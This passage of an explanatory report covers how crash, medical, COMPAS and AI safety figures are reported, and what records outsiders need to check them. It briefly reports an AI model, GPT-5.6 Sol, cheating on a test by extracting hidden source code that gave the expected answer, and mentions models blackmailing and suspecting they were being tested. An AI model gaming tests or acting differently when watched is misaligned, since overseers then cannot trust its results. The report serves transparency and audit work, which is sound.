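The Autosteer case shows why a numerator and denominator are not enough. If NHTSA had published the crashes and miles for each period, readers could have calculated the wide confidence interval around the reduction. But nothing about those totals looks odd, so the missing miles would have gone unnoticed. A flow diagram would have exposed them. Here it is as a table:

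| Cars | Number | Crashes before Autosteer |
|---|---|---|
| All cars in the data | 43,781 | 86 |
| Known to have driven before Autosteer | 28,904 | 83 |
| With some "before" miles in NHTSA's total | 14,639 | 68 |
| With the exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 |

NHTSA divided the crashes of all 43,781 cars by the "before" miles of only 14,639 of them. If the original report had included these four rows, readers could have spotted the problem in January 2017 without a lawsuit.

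A flow diagram can't count records that never existed, so it should start as early as possible. For a language model, it should begin with every run the testers started and then subtract crashes, refusals and runs flagged for cheating. If a developer excludes the 64 percent of runs that a model refused and reports misbehavior in 50 percent of the rest, the model misbehaved in 18 percent of all runs. Both rates are useful, and the diagram lets readers calculate one from the other.

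A published safety figure should also come with a definition of its metric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic gives some results as "pass@5," which is usually the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the pass@5 score would be 67 percent.

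If a safety figure is published with the number of excluded cases and the reasons for excluding them, readers can recalculate it with those cases included, as with the early sepsis cases left out of the test of Epic's second model.

A publisher that reports two treatments of missing cases could choose two that agree, so at least one should be unfavorable to the publisher's own conclusion, in line with the European Medicines Agency's approach. Alternatively, the publisher could report how bad the missing cases would have to be to reverse the result, so that readers can judge whether a reversal is plausible. Vandenbroucke and colleagues describe a 1959 calculation of this type for the ninefold risk of lung cancer among smokers. A hidden factor could explain that risk only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among other people. Similarly, Waymo's crash rate would match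 the human one only if more than three times as many incidents were reportable as IIHS counted.

Fixing rules in advance also forces a publisher to decide what it is measuring. An addendum on trial statistics from ICH, an international body that sets common standards for drug regulation, requires researchers to specify how they will account for events such as a patient's death during the trial. Each way of accounting for such events answers a different question, and the same is true of cheating by a language model. Because METR already had a rule for cheating, nobody could fairly accuse it of choosing 11.3 hours over 71 to make Sol look weaker.

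Developers often have good reason to keep test questions secret, but they can still publish their exclusion rules before a test. A rule such as "we repeat runs that end in a server error and count refusals separately" reveals nothing dangerous.

### Do publishers comply?

Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, which compared medical journals that endorse the CONSORT checklist with those that don't. Trials in the endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely. This doesn't prove that the checklist was the cause, because journals that endorse it may have been more careful anyway.

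Observational studies do worse at reporting missing data. In a survey that Vandenbroucke and colleagues cite, only 49 of 154 studies that followed people over time (32 percent) gave any information about participation. Later audits of two narrow fields also found gaps. *Dietary Intake Influences Metabolites in Healthy Infants* reports that fewer than half of 24 papers explained how they had addressed missing data or gave reasons for excluding people. *Weaknesses in the reporting of cross-sectional studies according to the STROBE statement* checked 17 papers on metabolic syndrome in Peru. The STROBE item on sensitivity analyses applied to 13 of them, and only one described such an analysis. Thirteen of the papers' authors replied to the auditors, and eight disagreed with the assessment, mostly about statistical methods and participant counts, so whether a paper meets an item is partly a matter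 of opinion.

Reed and colleagues did a similar audit of AI developers, using the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of 23 STREAM criteria in part or in full, but individual tests did much worse. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the three reports fully described how the developer drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what would disprove its conclusions. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so other developers probably did worse. They also came out before STREAM, so the audit can't show whether the standard has improved reporting since.

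In one of the audit's examples, OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59 percent, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators recommend a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The models may have tied on the easier version because it could no longer separate them.

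Reports from 2026 also vary in how much they disclose. METR published all three of its results for Sol and its reasons for distrusting them. The published rate for Claude Mythos 5.2 that leaves out refusals is hard to interpret without the excluded runs.

Critics of checklists commonly object that people can follow them on paper without doing better work. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* acknowledges that the plan for a badly designed trial could cover every item by fully describing the bad design. The criticism is fair for items that require only a description, since anyone can write "We handled missing data appropriately." Counts are harder to fudge because they have to add up, as they do for the 105 bars. A publisher could still invent them, and only access to the underlying records would reveal that.

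### Too many strata

Publishing results by stratum can also mislead readers, because small strata produce reversals by chance. Suppose that on every type of task, an old AI system has a 10 percent chance of failing each test and a new one has an 8 percent chance. Testers run each system on ten types of task, 200 times each. The new system has about a 1 percent chance of failing more often than the old one in total, but about a 22 percent chance of doing so within a single type of task. On average, the new system will look worse by chance on about two of the ten types, and the chance that it looks worse on at least one is about 91 percent.

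Someone who wanted to discredit the new system could publish results for only those two types of task, and a developer could publish only the types on which its system did best. Significance tests don't fully solve this, because even if the two systems were equally good, ten independent comparisons at the usual 0.05 threshold would have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" difference.

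The main defence is to choose a few strata in advance, state why, and publish the results for all of them. Road type is an obvious choice for cars. CONSORT requires researchers to separate the subgroup analyses they planned from those they thought of later. An unplanned split can still be worth reporting, since some real problems are unexpected, but it should count as a lead to check with new data. Testers can also divide the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so that each of ten comparisons needs a p-value below 0.005. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5 percent but makes real differences harder to detect.

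Small strata are noisy even when the publisher planned them. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent above the human rate, but with only two crashes, the true rate could be anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. One answer is partial pooling, which moves each stratum's result towards the overall result. The noisier the stratum, the further it moves:

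adjusted result = *w* × stratum's result + (1 − *w*) × overall result

The weight *w* is the variance due to real differences between strata, divided by the sum of that variance and the stratum's own chance variance. For crash rates, analysts apply the formula to the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. With two crashes, the chance variance is roughly 1/2. Suppose the real variance between cities is 1/4, which means that a typical city differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6. Then *w* is 1/3. Waymo's rate was 1.03 times the human rate in Austin and 0.32 times overall, so the adjusted ratio is

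1.03^(1/3) × 0.32^(2/3) = 0.47,

or 53 percent below the human rate. The interval still runs from about 79 percent below to 5 percent above, so the adjustment doesn't pretend that two crashes settle the matter.

Partial pooling assumes that Austin is broadly similar to the other cities. If something about Austin's streets causes trouble for Waymo's cars, the adjustment will hide part of the problem until more crashes happen. Hiding a problem this way is worse in a safety report than in most other uses of statistics, so publishers who use partial pooling should print the raw crash counts and miles for each stratum beside the adjusted results.

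## Which records outsiders need to check a safety figure

Outsiders can confirm a publisher's disclosures about how it handled its records only by seeing some of those records. There are three levels of access. Counts by stratum are totals for each subgroup, such as crashes and miles on highways. Record-level data have one row for each car, patient or test run, with the reason for any exclusion. Raw logs and transcripts, such as the full text of a test run, are the material that someone coded into those rows.

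### The level each case needed

| Case | Level of access | What it exposed, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Autosteer | Record-level data | Crashes of cars whose "before" miles were missing |
| Tesla's Autopilot and FSD figures | Counts by stratum | Different mixes of roads |
| Robotaxis | Record-level data with crash descriptions | Minor crashes that a human driver would not have reported |
| Crash registers | None of the three | Crashes that manufacturers never heard about |
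| Sepsis alarm | Raw logs | High scores that came after doctors had acted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts | Cheating that the scoring program had marked as success |
| Programmers and AI | Record-level data, in part | Tasks abandoned after the coin toss, but not those withheld before it |
| Pooled language model tests | Counts by stratum for gender-bias training, transcripts for blackmail | Losses on ambiguous questions, and runs in which the model suspected a test |

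Counts by stratum are easy to publish and carry little risk, but they cover only the splits that the publisher thought of. Four subtotals would have exposed Autosteer's missing miles, yet a publisher who overlooks a gap won't think to print the subtotals that show it. Outsiders can standardise Tesla's figures using its counts by road type, but to test its five-second rule they would need the time between FSD switching off and the impact for each crash.

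Outsiders need the raw material when they dispute how someone classified a record. METR found that Sol had extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer in one of its runs. That run could look like any other pass in a table of passes and failures.

Outsiders rarely need all the logs. Suppose a developer discards 1,000 test runs as server errors, but the model misbehaved in 5 percent of them. If an auditor, rather than the developer, picks 100 of the discarded runs at random and reads them, the auditor has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one case of misbehavior.

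### The smallest useful file

A record-level file needs a row for every unit that could have had an event, including the uneventful ones, because a list of events alone has no denominator. Eight fields would cover most of the problems in these cases:

| Field | Contents | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | A number assigned before anyone knows the outcome | Nobody notices deleted or duplicate rows |
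| System | The software or model version, and whether it was on | Results from different systems blend together |
| Exposure | Miles, hours or attempts, with start and end points | Analysts can't match events to use |
| Stratum | Road type, hospital ward or kind of task | Analysts can't standardise |
| Outcome | What happened and how severe it was, with separate codes for "nothing" and "unknown" | Missing values pass for zeros |
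| Time of outcome | The mileage, hour or step at which it happened | Analysts can't test a different cutoff |
| Source | Sensor, customer, scoring program or human reviewer | Uneven detection looks like uneven safety |
| Status | Used or excluded, and why | Analysts can't put excluded cases back |

NHTSA's Autosteer file did not distinguish unknown values from zeros. When a car's final odometer reading was missing, the spreadsheet subtracted an earlier reading from zero. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that this gave 11 cars negative mileage, or close to it.

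The rows marked as used should add up exactly to the published figure. If they do, an analyst can change the status of one group, such as refusals, and recalculate the figure. For a language model test, the file can identify each question by number instead of including its text, which keeps the test secret.

### What an open file showed about COMPAS

COMPAS is a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, ProPublica journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, looked up their later arrests, and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. They published their data, which researchers on algorithmic fairness have used heavily since. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that a main file contained far too many reoffenders.

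ProPublica wanted to know who had reoffended within two years of a COMPAS screening. Its arrest records ended in March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they were screened by about April 1, 2014. It applied that cutoff to people who had not reoffended but, by mistake or by choice, not to those who had. Someone screened in October 2014 therefore stayed in the file if police arrested them again and was removed if not. As a result, the file included 998 reoffenders who should have been left out.

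| | ProPublica's file | Same cutoff for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 3,251 (45.1%) | 2,253 (36.2%) |
| Share of people with medium or high scores who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| Share of people with low scores who did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with medium or high scores (false positives) | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Share of reoffenders with low scores (false negatives) | 37.4% | 37.3% |

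ProPublica's best-known finding still holds after the correction. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.8 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had medium or high scores. The correction removes only reoffenders, so it can't change these figures. Black reoffenders also remained less likely than white reoffenders to have low scores. The removed reoffenders had nearly the same scores as those who remained, so both before and after the correction, the odds of reoffending were 3.5 times as high for people with medium or high scores as for people with low scores.

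Northpointe had defended COMPAS with a different measure, how often its predictions turned out wrong, and correcting the file did change that measure. In ProPublica's file, 63 percent of Black and 59 percent of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. In the corrected file, the shares are 55 and 49 percent, so the gap grew from about 4 to 6 points.

Barenstein found the error by plotting how many people in the file were screened each week. Screenings of non-reoffenders stopped at April 1, 2014, while those of reoffenders continued until December. The plot required a screening date for every person, and a table of counts by race and score would have looked normal. Northpointe used the same file in its critique and missed the problem, so publishing data doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them soon. The file also can't show crimes that never led to an arrest.

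### Freedom of information after Argus Leader

The Autosteer file came out under the US Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential business information. For decades, according to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, appeals courts treated business information as confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get similar information in future. Greenberg Traurig's *US Supreme Court Broadens FOIA Exemption 4 for Confidential Materials* traces the competitive harm test to a 1974 decision. NHTSA relied on that test when it refused to release Tesla's data.

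The Supreme Court rejected that test on June 24, 2019, seven months after NHTSA released the file. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* records a 6–3 ruling that business information is confidential if its owner normally and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The agency no longer has to show competitive harm to use this exemption.

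The Autosteer data probably met both conditions, since Tesla had not published them and NHTSA had originally granted them confidential treatment. The same lawsuit would have been much harder to win a year later. Agencies can still release some data, because a company can hardly claim it was assured of privacy for a field that the regulator said in advance it would publish. But the law covers only records that an agency has, and NHTSA doesn't routinely collect the miles driven with driver assistance on.

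### Researcher access in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data directly from companies. It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to minors. The regulator in the country where the company is based, most often Ireland, decides on each application.

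The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on a request, but can extend the deadline if it gives reasons. The company must supply codebooks and change logs with the data. It can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would create a significant vulnerability. Commercial interests can justify tighter conditions but not an automatic refusal, so the rule favors researchers more than the American one does.

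In practice, few if any researchers have gained access. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian election. The team applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025 and was rejected the following February for failing five of seven criteria. It failed one because the proof of their university jobs was not in an official language of the deciding authority. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

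Accounts of what happened next conflict. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a mid-September conference talk in which the speaker said regulators had approved none. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using this kind of access to study Google's AI summaries.

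Vermeulen and Lemoine also explain that the law now applies to OpenAI because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on August 31, with obligations that start in January 2027. The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users, and it is unclear to what extent it covers ordinary chat. Researchers may be able to request records of how ChatGPT chooses its sources, but they have a weaker claim to records of the runs behind a safety test. Article 40 does not cover makers of cars or hospital software.

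Even a successful request may not provide record-level data. The law doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms narrow the word to aggregated, predefined datasets. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that contracts would keep researchers from sharing the data outside their team. Nobody else could then check the team's results the way Barenstein checked ProPublica's.

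### Evaluators under contract

An AI developer can also give an outside evaluator access under a contract. For its evaluation of Sol, METR got the model's raw reasoning, information about internal incidents, and a version of the model without safeguards. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report.

OpenAI had a legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR could freely publish anything based on information that is now public. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review only for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

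A developer's right to block or change an evaluator's report can create a selection effect even if the developer rarely uses it. If developers blocked the most damaging reports, the published ones would make their models look safer than the full set would. Evaluators could reduce this risk by announcing each evaluation when it starts and later stating whether the developer blocked or changed anything. Readers could then count the evaluations that never led to a report.

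### Proposals for audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to check developers' safety claims against non-public records. They propose four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Basis for the conclusions | Rough cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company about one system | $300,000 to $600,000 | False or incomplete statements by the company |
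| 2 | Direct evidence that auditors gather over months | $1 million or more | Systems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| 3 | Full access and continuous monitoring over years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Technical checks that assume the company may cheat | Several million dollars a year | New methods of evasion, compromised hardware |

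Level 1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers and want the most advanced ones to reach level 2 soon. At level 2, auditors could catch a company that had picked only its favorable results. Level 3 would be very difficult today, and level 4 is not yet feasible.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, starting in January 2028. This is progress, but a company can follow every rule and still publish a misleading percentage. Readers also can't recalculate a company's figures from a summary.

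The federal government has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but has shown it only to selected companies. More than 25 organizations have asked the White House to publish it, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which records the reviewers see or how they treat discarded runs.

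### Reasons to withhold records

Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing hospital and crash data, because a date, a town and a car model may be enough to identify someone. Outsiders couldn't check the sepsis alarm if every date were simply removed, but hours since admission would work as well as calendar dates. Similarly, the number of days ProPublica could follow each person would have been enough to reveal the COMPAS error without a screening date.

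Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold the eight fields above, because they contain no source code, sensor data or model weights. Competitors could use mileage by city to see where a robotaxi company is expanding, but Waymo publishes its mileage, and a company worried about this could delay publication.

Security is a good reason to hide some details of AI tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine a test. That is a reason to withhold the text of a question about making a pathogen, but not the number of runs that the tester excluded. Evaluators also have secrets to keep from developers, since a developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*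 (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets poorly.

Companies also fear hostile reanalysis, with some reason, because critics make mistakes too. But withholding data makes those mistakes harder to correct, as well as making criticism harder to produce. An outside recalculation of METR's forecast used a faulty filter, and one of METR's researchers could point this out because both sides had the data. ProPublica, a critic of COMPAS, also made an error, which came to light because it had published its file.

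### Checking records without publishing them

A secure data room lets approved researchers analyze records without taking them away, much like the "clean rooms" companies use when they negotiate mergers. Under the EU's rules for Article 40, the operator of such a room must log what researchers do and give them enough computing power. But few people get access. Barenstein's discovery took three years even though anyone could download the file, so a handful of approved researchers might never have made it.

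Researchers can also send their code to the company, which runs it on its records and returns only totals. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested software for mutually protected evaluations, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

Totals can still expose individuals, because subtracting one total from another may isolate a single person. A common defence is to add random noise to each count. At one widely used setting, the noise changes a count by no more than 3 about 95 percent of the time. That would hardly matter for Waymo's 372 incidents in the IIHS study, but its two crashes in Austin could be reported as anything from zero to five. Researchers who see only totals also can't look through the rows for oddities. A program that only added up NHTSA's columns would have reproduced the 39 percent fall. To find the gap, it would also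 have had to count blank cells.

An independent body could miss the same gap if it only repeats the publisher's arithmetic. It needs the original records and the freedom to try other rules, as the Michigan researchers did when they moved the cutoff for the sepsis alarm. It also needs secure funding. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may soften their findings if they depend on the company for future work or access, even when their fee doesn't depend on the result.

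None of these methods can recover records the developer deleted or never created, but some deletions leave traces. If a server numbers every test run when it starts, a missing number shows that someone removed a run. Auditors can also compare a developer's logs with its use of computing power. If the logs account for 500 runs but the developer used enough computing power for 800, it needs to explain the other 300. Brundage and colleagues also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, and want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a developer refuses access without good reason.

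These checks work for tests that ran on a developer's computers. They can't find a crash that the car didn't transmit and the driver didn't report, or a task that a programmer never submitted. Police reports and insurance claims can supply some of the missing crashes, but someone has to start collecting data on the rest, for example through the automatic crash notification that the NTSB wants in new cars.
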